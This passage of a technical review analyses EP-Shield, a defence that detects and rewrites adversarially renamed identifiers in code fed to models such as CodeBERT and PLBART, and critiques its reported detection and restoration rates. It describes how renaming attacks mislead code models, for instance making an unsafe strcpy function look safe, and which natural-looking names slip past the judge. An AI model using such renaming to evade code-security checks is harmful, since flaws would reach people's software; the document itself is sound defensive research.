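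All five judges preferred the suggested names to the programmers' own, and so did the human raters. If a judge generally favours names from language models, it may flag untampered code with clumsy names and miss an attack that uses names from a model.

Thresholds also don't carry over from one judge to another. In the study that included Sonar, the confusing names affected Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet most strongly. Llama 3.1-8B gave some classes different scores when asked again. A defender who replaces the judge with a newer model would need to remeasure the detection and false-alarm rates.

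### How many alarms are real?

A false-alarm rate of 3.91% sounds low, but its effect depends on how many inputs are attacks. Let p be the share of attacked inputs, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Suppose that D is 95.95% and F is 3.91%, the figures for ALERT against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 inputs contain 100 attacks and 99,900 clean programs. The judge flags about 96 of the attacks and 3,906 of the clean programs:

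96 / (96 + 3,906) = 2.4%

Someone who checked every alarm by hand would look at about 42 programs for each real attack. If one input in ten is an attack, about 73% of the same judge's alarms are real.

| Case | One input in 1,000 attacked | One input in ten attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT, CodeBERT, vulnerability detection, threshold 2 | 2.4% | 73% |
| The same, threshold 1 | 10% | 93% |
| Beam-Attack, PLBART, summarisation, threshold 2 | 0.6% | 38% |

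Lowering the threshold to 1 makes each alarm more likely to be real, but the judge then misses about a third of ALERT's examples. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real while keeping the 95.95% detection rate.

The real share of attacked inputs is unknown and probably changes over time. Most published attacks send the victim model hundreds or thousands of versions of the same program, so the share could rise sharply during an attack. A sudden run of alarms from one user would therefore be much stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm.

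False alarms also do less harm if the system doesn't reject the code. When EP-Shield flags code, it renames identifiers, so a false alarm only matters if the new names make the victim model's answer worse.

### The judge could see the original

The detection rates in these calculations come from tests in which GPT-4 was given both the original program and the altered one. A deployed judge has only the submitted program. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the prompt has to change for deployment, but they don't report detection rates for a judge without the original.

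The original code shows which names changed and what they used to be. That probably makes little difference for `swapBlace`, which looks wrong by itself, but it could matter a lot when the new name is plausible but less fitting than the old one. In the C function from the first section, renaming `user_input` to `fixed_title` and `buffer` to `title` produces code that looks coherent. The new names are obviously worse descriptions of what the function handles when compared with the original, but a judge without the original might miss the change.

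The prompt also stated that the second program was adversarial and that only the names differed, so GPT-4 didn't have to decide whether an attack had taken place. That is a reasonable way to compare the quality of attacks, but a detector has to allow for most of the programs it checks not having been tampered with.

The original program may matter less than this suggests. An earlier edition of He and colleagues' review describes a study in which giving a language-model judge a reference solution didn't generally improve its assessment of generated code. But that result may not apply here, because a reference solution shows only one way to do a task, whereas the original differs from the altered program only in its names.

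The false-alarm rates are similarly uncertain. They come from the fine-tuned judge instead of GPT-4, so the base-rate calculation combines results from two judges that don't always agree. Mu and colleagues also don't say what the judge was given in place of an original when it evaluated clean code. If it was given the same program twice, there were no changed names to flag, and the real false-alarm rate could be higher.

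A fairer test would mix clean and altered programs, show them to the judge one at a time without labels, and measure both rates on the same judge. Until someone runs this test, the 95.95% is probably too optimistic for a deployed detector, and so are the 2.4% and 73% that follow from it.

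## How does the purifier rewrite suspicious code?

When the judge gives a program a low naturalness score, EP-Shield *purifies* the program, rewriting it to remove the adversarial change before the victim model reads it. EP-Shield does not change the victim model.

### From attacks to training data

Mu and colleagues built the purifier in four steps:

1. They collected the more than 50,000 successful adversarial examples that GPT-4 also scored for naturalness.
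2. They gave these programs to GPT-4, which looked for the replaced names and proposed plausible ones.
3. They ran the victim model on each rewrite and kept the rewrites that restored the right answer. More than 46,000 passed.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on half of these rewrites, in addition to its training as a judge.

In the second step, GPT-4 receives only the altered program and instructions. The prompt describes the code as attacked and instructs GPT-4 to find the replaced identifiers and give them names that the original might have used, or that at least seem reasonable. The judge's criteria for a good name apply here too. GPT-4 must change only identifier names, keep the code compilable, and output only the code. The prompt doesn't mention the victim's task or the right answer, so GPT-4 can't pick names to suit a particular verdict.

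The paper describes the rewriting, like the scoring, as step-by-step reasoning. But GPT-4 wrote an analysis before each score, and when rewriting it is allowed to write only code, so it can't write out its reasoning first. The prompt also assumes that an attack took place. After a false alarm, the purifier would search unaltered code for replaced names and would probably rename something anyway.

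The filter in the third step checks only whether the victim model answers correctly, so a rewrite can pass even if GPT-4 also changed the program's logic. Roughly 8% of the programs dropped out between the first and third steps, so the purifier never trained on them, and they are probably the hardest cases. A defender can't apply the same filter to live code, because it requires knowing the right answer.

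### The two training objectives

Mu and colleagues give one objective for scoring and one for purification:

L_e = E[log P(e, NES | Ins_e, c_o, c_a)]

L_p = E[log P(c_p | Ins_p, c_o, c_a)]

The symbols mean:

- **P(A | B):** the probability that EP-Shield assigns to the output A when its input is B.
- **E:** the average over all training examples.
- **Ins_e and Ins_p:** the instructions for scoring and for purifying, which are the same ones GPT-4 received.
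- **c_o, c_a and c_p:** the original, attacked and purified versions of the program.
- **e and NES:** GPT-4's written analysis and its naturalness score.

Training makes both averages as high as possible. EP-Shield writes one token at a time, so the logarithm in L_p is a sum with one term for each token t of the purified program:

log P(t₁ | input) + log P(t₂ | input, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | input, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

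Most of these tokens are copies from the input, since only the names should change. The model therefore learns to copy code accurately and to choose the names that GPT-4 chose. Suppose GPT-4 wrote `mantissa`, counted here as one token, and EP-Shield gives it a probability of 0.5. That token contributes log 0.5, or about −0.69, even if the other 0.5 went to an equally good name. The victim model doesn't appear in either objective and affects training only through the choice of examples.

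### Does the purifier get the original code?

The second objective lists the original program, c_o, among its inputs, but the printed purification prompt includes only the attacked program, c_a. The scoring prompt includes both programs, so scoring has no such conflict.

This matters because a model that has both the original and the submitted program can find every replaced name by comparing them. At deployment the purifier, like the judge, has only the submitted program. A defender who had the original could give that to the victim model instead. If Mu and colleagues trained EP-Shield with the original, they trained it on an easier task than the one it performs in deployment. If they also tested it that way, its success rates are too high.

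The discrepancy could be a mistake, with the inputs carried over from the first objective. However, the paper also says that the two datasets have the same structure, which suggests that the original was in both. The names that EP-Shield produces can't show which explanation is right. It was trained to reproduce GPT-4's rewrites, so if GPT-4 worked without the original, EP-Shield would learn to write GPT-4's kind of names whether or not the original was in both datasets.

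### One method in three versions

Mu and colleagues illustrate the process with a Java method that turns four bytes into a floating-point number. The first byte, `a`, holds the sign and the exponent. The other three, `b`, `c` and `d`, hold the digits, called the mantissa. The method joins these three into one number, `mant`, and returns 0 if that number is zero. Otherwise it reads the sign, `sgn` (1 or −1), from the highest bit of `a`, and gets the exponent, `exp`, by subtracting 64 from the value of the other seven bits. It then uses the library method `Math.pow` to calculate

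sgn × 16^(exp − 6) × mant

The attack changed two names, and EP-Shield then changed all eight:

| Original | Attacked | Purified |
|---|---|---|
| `float4` | `f256` | `calculateFloat` |
| `a` | `a` | `byte1` |
| `b` | `b` | `byte2` |
| `c` | `c` | `byte3` |
| `d` | `j` | `byte4` |
| `sgn` | `sgn` | `sign` |
| `mant` | `mant` | `mantissa` |
| `exp` | `exp` | `exponent` |

All three versions do the same calculation. Given the bytes 194, 118, 160 and 0, for example, each returns −118.625. But the victim model summarised them differently:

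| Version | Summary | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Calculate a float floating point number. | 25.28 |
| Attacked | Calculate the F256 value of two bits | 0.0 |
| Purified | Calculate a float from four bytes. | 27.16 |

BLEU-4 measures how much a summary overlaps with the reference in single words and in runs of two, three and four words, then combines the four overlaps by multiplication. In the standard version, one overlap of zero makes the whole score zero, so a summary can score 0.0 even if it shares words with the reference.

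The difference between 25.28 and 27.16 is too small to mean much for one sentence. The last summary's wording is more interesting because it includes "byte", a word found in neither the original code nor the attacked code. EP-Shield added the word to the parameter names, and the victim model then used it in the summary. Purification can therefore add information to a program as well as remove a false hint. The added information helps if the purifier interpreted the code correctly and does harm otherwise.

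None of the purified names matches the original. Purification only has to satisfy

f(p(x_adv)) = y

where p(x_adv) is the purified program, f the victim model and y the right answer. The purified program doesn't have to equal the original x. That makes the task much easier, since exact names are hard to guess. Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*, trained a model to restore lost names in decompiled C code, and it recovered the developers' own names 66.4% of the time.

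EP-Shield also broke one of its rules in this example by reordering the variable declarations. The original declares `sgn, mant, exp`, while the purified version declares `mantissa, exponent, sign`. The order makes no difference here, but if each declaration also read the next value from a file, swapping them would change the result.

### How a rewrite can fail

EP-Shield rewrites a copy of the program for the victim model to read and leaves the original untouched, so a bad rewrite can't break the software. But the victim's answer is about the copy and may be wrong for the real program. Suppose the purifier replaced an unsafe `strcpy` with a version that checks the length. The victim would correctly call the copy safe, but the flaw would remain in the code that people run. If the victim model repairs code, its patch will contain the purified names, and someone has to change them back to the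 originals.

Even a pure renaming can change what a program does if a new name clashes with an existing one. Take this invented class:

```java
class Budget {
    int total = 100;
    int remaining(int x) { return total - x; }
}
```

If the purifier renames `x` to `total`, the method returns `total - total`, which is always 0. The code still compiles, because Java allows a parameter to hide a field of the same name.

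The purifier, like an attacker, must also leave library names alone, since changing `Math.pow` to `Math.power` would call a method that doesn't exist. When the input is a single function, it can be hard to tell which of the functions it calls come from a library. In some languages, the length of a name matters too. *ALIAS* (2026), a study of TLA+ specifications, left keywords and standard module names alone and gave every new name the same length as the old one, because TLA+ groups some conditions by the column they start in. Checking tools confirmed that the renamed copies still worked.

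Language models also make changes nobody asked for. *An Empirical Study on the Potential of LLMs in Automated Software Refactoring* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 180 improvements to real Java code, 80 of which were renaming tasks. The two models returned 144 renamed versions, and five contained bugs. In another task, GPT-4 correctly removed an unnecessary variable but also shortened a nearby `if` statement, which removed a check for a missing value.

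Heavier rewriting goes wrong far more often. In *JsDeObsBench*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) asked six models to make obfuscated JavaScript readable again. On average, only 2.76% of the results failed to parse, but 37.40% failed when run on test cases. GPT-4o passed 93.42% of the time, while CodeLlama, which has 7 billion parameters like EP-Shield, passed only 60.09% of the time. Most of the seven kinds of obfuscation went well beyond renaming, so EP-Shield should do better than these rates. However, Mu and colleagues don't report how often its rewrites preserve behaviour.

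The purifier can also misunderstand what the code is for. Liu and colleagues describe a constant in the Hadoop project called `MAX_CAPACITY`, used in this line:

```java
capacity = Math.max(capacity, MAX_CAPACITY);
```

`Math.max` returns the larger of two values, so the constant is the smallest capacity allowed, and the developers later renamed it `MIN_CAPACITY`. GPT-4 never suggested this change, and even with the best prompt it described the old name as clear. A purifier that makes the same mistake would leave a false name in place or choose other names to match it. Newer models may do better. In a single run on readable code, Guzmán Lorenzo found that Claude Opus 4.6 detected reversed physics names from the plus and minus signs in the formulas.

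### Checking a rewrite

Mu and colleagues ask for compilable code with only the names changed, but they don't describe an automatic check of either condition. Compiling the rewrite is an obvious first check. Unit tests are of limited help, because most submitted snippets don't have any. Even with 102 unit tests, Liu and colleagues caught only 4 of the 22 buggy rewrites in their study, and developers found the rest by reading the code.

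A stricter check is possible because renaming should leave the syntax tree unchanged, as *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out. A checker can parse both versions, replace every name the program defines with a blank, and compare the trees. It keeps library names, so it also detects changes to them.

Besides having an identical tree, the rewritten code must keep each use of a name referring to the same variable as before. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) illustrates this with two ways of swapping a program's names. Applying one fixed swap everywhere keeps the links between where a variable gets its value and where the program uses it, while choosing a new name separately at each place breaks them. A checker can test for this by going through both trees together and requiring every variable to correspond to exactly one variable in the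 other version.

These checks would catch different failures from this section:

| Failure | Compiler | Tree comparison | Matching of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Math.pow` becomes `Math.power` | caught | caught | not needed |
| Lost check for a missing value | missed | caught | not needed |
| `total - x` becomes `total - total` | missed | missed | caught |
| Reordered declaration in `float4` | missed | missed | caught |
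| Plausible names for the wrong purpose | missed | missed | missed |

A strict checker would therefore reject the paper's own example, even though that rewrite is harmless. Comparing structure cannot catch the last failure, because the program is unchanged and only its description is wrong.

Compiler researchers already use this kind of check. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) describes a compiler in which an ordinary program renames the variables and a formally verified checker then confirms that nothing else has changed. Bugs in the renaming program are tolerable as long as the checker is correct.

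It would be simpler still to use the language model only to suggest names, not to write code. The open-source tool *Deobfuscate Javascript code using LLMs ("AI")* does this, and a conventional program applies the names to the syntax tree. *From Obfuscated to Obvious* (2025) takes the same approach. For `float4`, this would give the same eight names without changing the order of the declaration, and the list of changes would make it easy to translate a patch back. Liu and colleagues instead identify the changes a model has made and repeat them on the original code with a standard programming tool. On the 22 buggy rewrites, this reproduced 32 of the 35 intended changes without any of the bugs.

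A defender also has to decide what happens when a rewrite fails a check. *RefactorAssist* (2026) first tries simple automatic repairs, such as restoring an import that the model deleted, and prompts a model to try again only if those fail. Google's JavaScript tool, described in *CASCADE* (2025), ignores a model's output if it doesn't fit a fixed rule. Ignoring a failed rewrite would be risky for EP-Shield, because the victim model would then receive the code that the judge had flagged. Requesting another rewrite or sending the program to a human reviewer would be safer.

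## Does purification restore the right answers?

Mu and colleagues tested whether the victim model answers correctly again after the purifier rewrites a successful adversarial example. They used the same 36 combinations as in the attack experiments: three victim models (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART), three tasks, and four attacks (ALERT, Beam-Attack, MHM and WIR-Random).

They compared the purifier with GPT-4, which wrote the purifier's training examples, and with *adversarial fine-tuning*, which trains the victim model further on attacked programs with their correct labels. The defence success rates, in percent and averaged over the four attacks, were:

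| Task | Victim model | Adversarial fine-tuning | GPT-4 | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 89.32 | 96.73 | 98.81 |
| | CodeGPT | 20.82 | 97.58 | 98.22 |
| | PLBART | 89.77 | 99.02 | 98.64 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 92.22 | 98.23 | 95.93 |
| | CodeGPT | 88.45 | 95.78 | 93.39 |
| | PLBART | 87.51 | 86.06 | 87.24 |
| Summarisation | CodeBERT | 74.74 | 92.02 | 91.08 |
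| | CodeGPT | 65.86 | 89.76 | 89.00 |
| | PLBART | 80.22 | 91.01 | 89.70 |

EP-Shield beats adversarial fine-tuning in eight of the nine rows and is never more than 2.4 percentage points behind GPT-4. The paper's introduction gives EP-Shield's success rates as about 99% for clone detection, 95% for vulnerability detection and 90% for summarisation. The figure for vulnerability detection is somewhat high, since the average over the three victim models is 92%.

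EP-Shield loses only one row, vulnerability detection with PLBART, and that row is nearly a tie. It does slightly better against MHM and WIR-Random and slightly worse against ALERT and Beam-Attack, and all four gaps are under two points. Surprisingly, all three defences do relatively badly here, even though PLBART was the most accurate of the three detectors on clean code, at 99.62%. The paper doesn't explain this.

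It also doesn't explain why adversarial fine-tuning fell to 20.82% on clone detection with CodeGPT. The rate was between 15% and 24% for every attack, so the problem probably lies in the retrained model. Perhaps the training run failed and the model began to give nearly every pair of programs the same label. Its accuracy on clean code would show whether this happened, but Mu and colleagues don't report it. Adversarial fine-tuning can also backfire in other ways. When Sun and colleagues used it on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of optimised names rose from 43.49% to 89.56%. However, they searched for a new name after the training, whereas CodeGPT failed on a fixed set of examples.

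The abstract's claim that EP-Shield improves on adversarial fine-tuning by "up to 83.36%" comes from this row, ALERT's attack on CodeGPT in clone detection. (The paper's table gives 83.63 points, so two digits seem to be swapped.) EP-Shield leads adversarial fine-tuning by an average of 17 points over all nine rows, but by about 9.5 without this one.

### What the training adds

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model behind EP-Shield, could already purify code before fine-tuning. The paper compares the model before and after fine-tuning only on clone detection. The original model restored 64% to 81% of the adversarial examples, depending on the victim model and attack. Fine-tuning raised this to 95% to 99%, an average gain of 24 percentage points.

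The gain was largest for MHM, at 28 to 34 points. Before the fine-tuning, MHM's examples were the hardest to restore for all three victim models, even though their strange names are the easiest for the judge to spot. Replacing a bad name apparently takes a different skill from finding it. ALERT's names stay close to the originals, so they may still indicate a variable's purpose, which MHM's random words do not.

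The model could have learned a general skill at naming, or just the names that GPT-4 tends to choose for these particular datasets. Mu and colleagues checked this with RNNS, an attack that was absent from the training data, and with authorship attribution, the task of identifying who wrote a program. The authorship tests used a new dataset, Google Code Jam, and only one victim model. The success rates, in percent, were:

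| Task | Victim model | Attack | Adversarial fine-tuning | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | RNNS | 73.02 | 99.50 |
| | CodeGPT | RNNS | 66.00 | 97.34 |
| | PLBART | RNNS | 82.35 | 87.32 |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | MHM | 58.43 | 70.76 |
| | CodeBERT | ALERT | 65.38 | 76.92 |
| | CodeBERT | RNNS | 60.92 | 68.97 |

The purifier works well against RNNS on vulnerability detection. RNNS wasn't one of the four attacks it trained on, so it hasn't just learned to undo those. But the programs RNNS attacked came from the same benchmark as the purifier's training data, so this result doesn't show how well it handles renamed variables in other kinds of code.

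Authorship attribution is the only test on unfamiliar code, and there the success rate drops to between 69% and 77%. The paper describes both the dataset and the attacks as unseen, which is true only for RNNS. The samples also seem to be small. The percentages for ALERT fit a sample of 26 programs, with 17 successes for adversarial fine-tuning and 20 for EP-Shield.

The drop may be due less to unfamiliar code than to lost evidence of authorship. Programmers have their own naming habits, which a model can use to identify them. The purifier replaces suspicious names with conventional ones, so it may remove some of the author's style along with the attack. Testing the purifier on vulnerability detection with a new dataset would separate the two explanations.

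### Did GPT-4 solve the test cases first?

Mu and colleagues trained the purifier on half of the GPT-4 rewrites that had restored the right answer. They seem to have tested it only on the other half, which would mean that GPT-4 had already fixed every test program.

The published percentages support this reading. For ALERT's attack on CodeBERT in vulnerability detection, the judge's marks suggest there were 222 adversarial examples. GPT-4's success rate of 98.65% is 219 out of 222. Half of 219, rounded up, is 110, and EP-Shield's rate of 97.27% is 107 out of 110. Half of 222 is 111, and no whole number of successes out of 111 gives 97.27%.

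The same calculation works for both attacks with few successes on vulnerability detection and for all three victim models. The paper doesn't print these counts, so they are inferences from its percentages:

| Attack | Victim model | Restored by GPT-4 | Restored by EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | CodeBERT | 219 of 222 | 107 of 110 |
| | CodeGPT | 314 of 329 | 147 of 157 |
| | PLBART | 773 of 945 | 337 of 387 |
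| Beam-Attack | CodeBERT | 63 of 64 | 30 of 32 |
| | CodeGPT | 229 of 244 | 105 of 115 |
| | PLBART | 416 of 490 | 175 of 208 |

In every row, the total for EP-Shield is half of GPT-4's successes. In four of the six, half of the full set can't produce the published rate. (For the other two, ALERT on PLBART and Beam-Attack on CodeBERT, both readings fit.)

EP-Shield's and GPT-4's success rates are not directly comparable because they cover different examples. On ALERT's examples for PLBART, GPT-4's 81.80% covers all 945, while EP-Shield's 87.08% covers only 387 that GPT-4 had solved. GPT-4 would therefore score 100% on those 387 programs, and EP-Shield failed on 50 of them. On examples GPT-4 had solved, EP-Shield trails it by about 1 to 2 points on clone detection, 9 to 11 on summarisation and nearly 13 on vulnerability detection with PLBART.

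It also means that the published rates probably overstate how many adversarial examples EP-Shield can restore. Let g be GPT-4's success rate on all examples and r the purifier's rate on those that GPT-4 solved. If the purifier fixes none of GPT-4's failures, its rate over all examples is g × r. If it fixes every one, the rate is g × r + (1 − g). For ALERT's attack on PLBART, this gives a range from

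0.818 × 0.871 = 71%

to 89%. The truth is probably nearer the lower end, because a program that defeated GPT-4 is likely to be hard for a smaller model trained to imitate it.

Averaged over the four attacks, the lower ends are 96% to 98% for clone detection and 80% to 84% for summarisation. For vulnerability detection they are 94% with CodeBERT, 89% with CodeGPT and 75% with PLBART. Even these are higher than the reported rates for adversarial fine-tuning in the same eight rows as before, though sometimes by only a point or two. So the filter weakens the claim that a 7-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4 much more than the claim that purification beats adversarial fine-tuning.

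The second comparison also has a problem, because five of the six corresponding rates for adversarial fine-tuning don't fit the totals in the table, whether the total is the full set, GPT-4's successes or half of either. For Beam-Attack on CodeBERT, for example, the reported rate is 89.16%, but 57 out of 64 is 89.06% and no count out of 32 comes close. Mu and colleagues may have tested adversarial fine-tuning on different examples or averaged several training runs, but they don't specify which.

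### Familiar functions and small samples

Mu and colleagues attacked the same datasets with four attacks and three victim models, so a single function can appear in the pool in up to twelve altered versions. They don't mention keeping all versions of a function in the same half of the data. Suppose they split the pool at random and a test program has three other versions in the pool. The chance that at least one of these is in the training half is

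1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%

The purifier would then have trained on the same function, with GPT-4's names as the target, and could partly be reproducing memorized names. Clone detection adds another source of overlap because its inputs are pairs, and one function can appear in many pairs. This might be one reason the rates are highest there. Splitting the data by original function would remove the overlap.

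Some of the samples are also very small. Beam-Attack fooled CodeBERT's vulnerability detector so rarely that EP-Shield's 93.75% apparently comes from 32 programs. One more failure would lower it by three points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 98%. This rate makes up a quarter of the published average for CodeBERT, the same weight as the rate for MHM, an attack that succeeds far more often.

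The choice of victim models also limits the results. All three date from 2020 or 2021, and they score between 96% and 99.6% on clean code in clone and vulnerability detection. A model this accurate should usually return to the right label once the misleading name is removed. A weaker detector, such as CodeBERT on the Devign dataset, probably gives less confident answers, which a rewrite could either correct or make wrong. Mu and colleagues didn't test such a detector or a current large model.

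Success is harder to interpret for summarisation because the paper doesn't define when a summary counts as restored. If it uses a BLEU-4 cut-off of zero, as Duan and colleagues do, even a poor summary might count.

### From two scores to one system

The judge and the purifier have separate scores, but a deployed system needs both to work on the same program. The purifier's tests included adversarial examples that the judge would have missed, and these would reach the victim model unchanged in deployment.

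A short calculation combines the two. Let:

- a be the victim model's clean accuracy,
- s the attack success rate,
- d the share of successful adversarial examples that the judge flags,
- r the share of flagged examples on which the purifier restores the right answer.

Of all programs, the victim model gets a share a right before the attack. The attack leaves a(1 − s) of these right and turns a·s wrong. The judge flags a·s·d, and the purifier restores a·s·d·r. The accuracy under attack is therefore

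a[(1 − s) + s·d·r]

For ALERT's attack on PLBART in vulnerability detection, a is 99.62%, s is 15.21%, d is 89.63% and r is 87.08%. EP-Shield raises accuracy under attack from 84.5% to 96.3%.

Summarisation has no simple accuracy, so the next table sets a to 1 and counts only the summaries that were good before the attack. The victim model is PLBART, and the judge flags every program with a naturalness score of 1 or 2:

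| Attack | s | d | r | d·r | Still good, no defence | Still good, EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 91.80% | 97.47% | 91.94% | 90% | 8% | 90% |
| WIR-Random | 64.86% | 97.09% | 88.06% | 85% | 35% | 91% |
| ALERT | 59.43% | 70.05% | 89.69% | 63% | 41% | 78% |
| Beam-Attack | 65.34% | 53.05% | 89.12% | 47% | 35% | 66% |

For Beam-Attack, the purifier's success rate is 89%, but the whole system restores only 47% of the spoiled summaries because the judge misses nearly half of them. MHM does the most damage without a defence, but Beam-Attack does the most with EP-Shield in place. An attacker who can choose among the four attacks would pick Beam-Attack, so an average over all four makes the defence look stronger than it would be in use.

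Raising the judge's threshold from 2 to 3 would increase the share of summaries that stay good under Beam-Attack from 66% to 78%, but it would also cause more false alarms on clean code.

The formula relies on several assumptions:

- The purifier does equally well on flagged examples and on all examples. Flagged names are stranger, which could make them easier or harder to replace.
- Programs on which the attack failed keep their right answers, even if the judge flags them and the purifier rewrites them.
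- Programs that the victim model first got wrong stay wrong.
- The attacker doesn't respond to the defence.

The values of d and r are also optimistic, because d comes from a judge that could compare each program with its original, and r probably excludes GPT-4's failures. For Beam-Attack, using the lower end of r, 81%, reduces d·r from 47% to 43%, before any correction to d.

### The missing number

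A defence can also spoil answers that nobody attacked. Let f be the false-alarm rate and h the share of right answers that a needless rewrite turns wrong. Accuracy on clean inputs is then

a(1 − f·h)

This estimate assumes that false alarms are equally common among programs the victim model gets right and those it gets wrong. It also ignores cases where better names correct a wrong answer, so it slightly overstates the damage.

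Mu and colleagues report f but not h, which they could have measured by purifying the clean programs that the judge flagged and running the victim models on the purified versions. Without h, we cannot tell whether EP-Shield improves accuracy overall.

How much h matters depends on how common attacks are. If p is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, EP-Shield raises total accuracy only when

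p·s·d·r > (1 − p)·f·h

Take Beam-Attack on PLBART's summaries again, where s·d·r is 0.31 and f is 9.47%. If one input in ten is an attack, the defence pays off as long as h is below 36%, which seems a low bar. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, h has to be below 0.33%, so even one spoiled answer in 300 needless rewrites would be too many. (This counts all errors equally. Someone checking code for vulnerabilities may accept several spoiled answers on clean code to catch one flaw that an attacker has disguised.)

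The nearest measurements come from Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*. They asked seven models to translate obfuscated programs into Python, once directly and once after the same model had tried to restore readable code. Unit tests decided whether each translation worked. The *rescue rate* is the share of programs broken by obfuscation that restoration recovered, and the *degradation rate* is the share of programs that a model handled correctly despite the obfuscation but got wrong after restoration:

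| Model or setting | Rescue rate | Degradation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 64.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 58.3% | 27.6% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 32.2% | 33.5% |
| Identifier renaming in Java, average of seven models | 50.7% | 23.4% |

Even GPT-4.1 did worse overall with restoration, passing 86.8% of the tests instead of 90.0%. It already handled most of the obfuscated programs, so restoration could break more answers than it fixed, even with a low degradation rate and a high rescue rate. Some answers got worse because restoration changed what the program did. In one case, a model restoring a Java program that summed an array changed the end of the loop from `arr.length` to `arr.length - 1`, which skipped the last element.

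These degradation rates are only a rough guide to h. Wen, Guo and colleagues started from obfuscated code, which needs much heavier rewriting than clean code with a few clumsy names, and unlike EP-Shield, their models weren't trained for the job. If h were 8.4%, GPT-4.1's rate, false alarms would spoil about 0.3% of right answers in vulnerability detection. If h were 23.4%, the rate for renaming in Java, they would spoil about 2.2% of good summaries. Both losses are small, but both values of h are far above the 0.33% limit for rare attacks.

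Measuring a whole defended system avoids having to estimate these parts. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for ENBECOME, a defence that makes small random changes to names and takes a vote over the victim model's answers. On defect detection with CodeBERT, ENBECOME cut the average attack success rate from 42.43% to 9.74%. Clean accuracy rose from 61.86% to 62.15% in the paper's table, though the abstract calls this a 0.29% drop. ENBECOME changes every input, so the clean accuracy already includes any harm it does. The results aren't directly comparable with EP-Shield's. Both defences were tested against MHM and ALERT, but CodeBERT's clean accuracy was 98.90% in the tests by Mu and colleagues, so the two sets of detection data evidently differ.

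### Evidence from other researchers

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of EP-Shield. The closest test is in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), which used ten language models to rewrite code containing backdoor triggers. The models often disrupted more than 95% of the triggers from two older attacks, one of which inserts dead code. The best disruption rate for triggers made from semantics-preserving changes to the code was only 48.17%, by Qwen2.5-14B, and larger models did worse.

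A rewrite can disrupt a backdoor trigger just by changing it, without finding a good name or working out what the program does. Still, the result suggests that a language model rewriting code removes changes that look out of place much more reliably than changes that look like ordinary code. EP-Shield's judge is also less reliable against Beam-Attack's more natural names.

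## How do other defences compare?

EP-Shield leaves the victim model unchanged and rewrites only the programs its judge flags. A defender could instead rewrite every program, use the victim model's behaviour to find a harmful name, or change the victim model so that names affect it less. None of these methods needs a naturalness judge, so an attack can't get past them just by using ordinary-looking names.

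### Renaming everything

*Normalisation* means rewriting every input into one standard form, whether or not it looks suspicious. UniCode, the defence in the *UNICODE* release, does this in two stages. The first replaces every identifier with a placeholder. In the second, a language model such as GPT-4o-mini reads the code and replaces the placeholders with meaningful names. The defender then fine-tunes the victim model on code processed this way, so that it trains on the same kind of names it will receive in use.

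The first stage does most of the work against renaming. Take the unsafe C function from the first section, which the attacker renamed from `copy_request` to `show_label`. If the defender numbers the placeholders in order of appearance, both versions become:

```c
static size_t func0(char *var0, const char *var1) {
    char var2[16];
    strcpy(var2, var1);
    strcpy(var0, var2);
    return strlen(var2);
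}
```

Let n(x) be the standard form of program x, and f the victim model. If the attacker changes only names that the first stage replaces, then n(x_adv) = n(x), and therefore

f(n(x_adv)) = f(n(x))

The answer can't change, whatever names the attacker picks. *UNICODE* doesn't present this as a formal guarantee, and it could fail if the language model chooses different names when given the same code twice, or if the attacker also edits the code's structure, which changes the standard form.

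The drawback is that accurate names disappear too. The name `user_input` contained useful information that the language model now has to guess from the rest of the code. Shen and colleagues found that even a model trained on placeholders writes worse summaries without the original names. UniCode's second stage can recover some of this information, but only to the extent that the code shows what the names should be.

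*UNICODE* reports that its defence was the best on 82.22% of test subjects (consistent with 37 of 45), with average improvements of 9.86% to 46.1% over the other methods. Those methods include CodeDenoise, described below, and the attacks ALERT and CODA, which presumably supplied examples for adversarial fine-tuning. The release's description doesn't give the attack success rates behind these averages. It also gives only one clean accuracy per model, so it doesn't show how much the renaming lowers accuracy.

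*CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) normalises code at several levels, since attackers can change more than names. The same rewriting is applied to the victim model's training data and to every later input. Over 27 combinations of attack, model and task, the method stopped 95.33% of attacks on average and was more time-efficient than adversarial training.

Normalisation also covers attacks that EP-Shield's judge misses, including nearly half of Beam-Attack's successful examples against PLBART's summaries. But the defender has to retrain the victim model on the standard form, which usually isn't possible with a commercial model.

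### Finding the harmful name

Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, wanted to correct a deployed model's ordinary mistakes, which often depend on one misleading name. In their example, a model based on CodeBERT mistook a bubble sort for a selection sort, and the name that contributed most was `a1_selection`. Renaming it `count` corrected the answer, while 20 random names did not. Their method, CodeDenoise, works in three steps:

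1. **Look for an unstable answer.** CodeDenoise makes as many copies of the program as it has identifiers and renames one random identifier in each. If the victim model's most common answer on the copies differs from its original answer, the program goes on to the next step.
2. **Rank the names.** CodeDenoise averages the victim's attention weights, which indicate how much a Transformer draws on each token, and starts with the name that has the highest weight.
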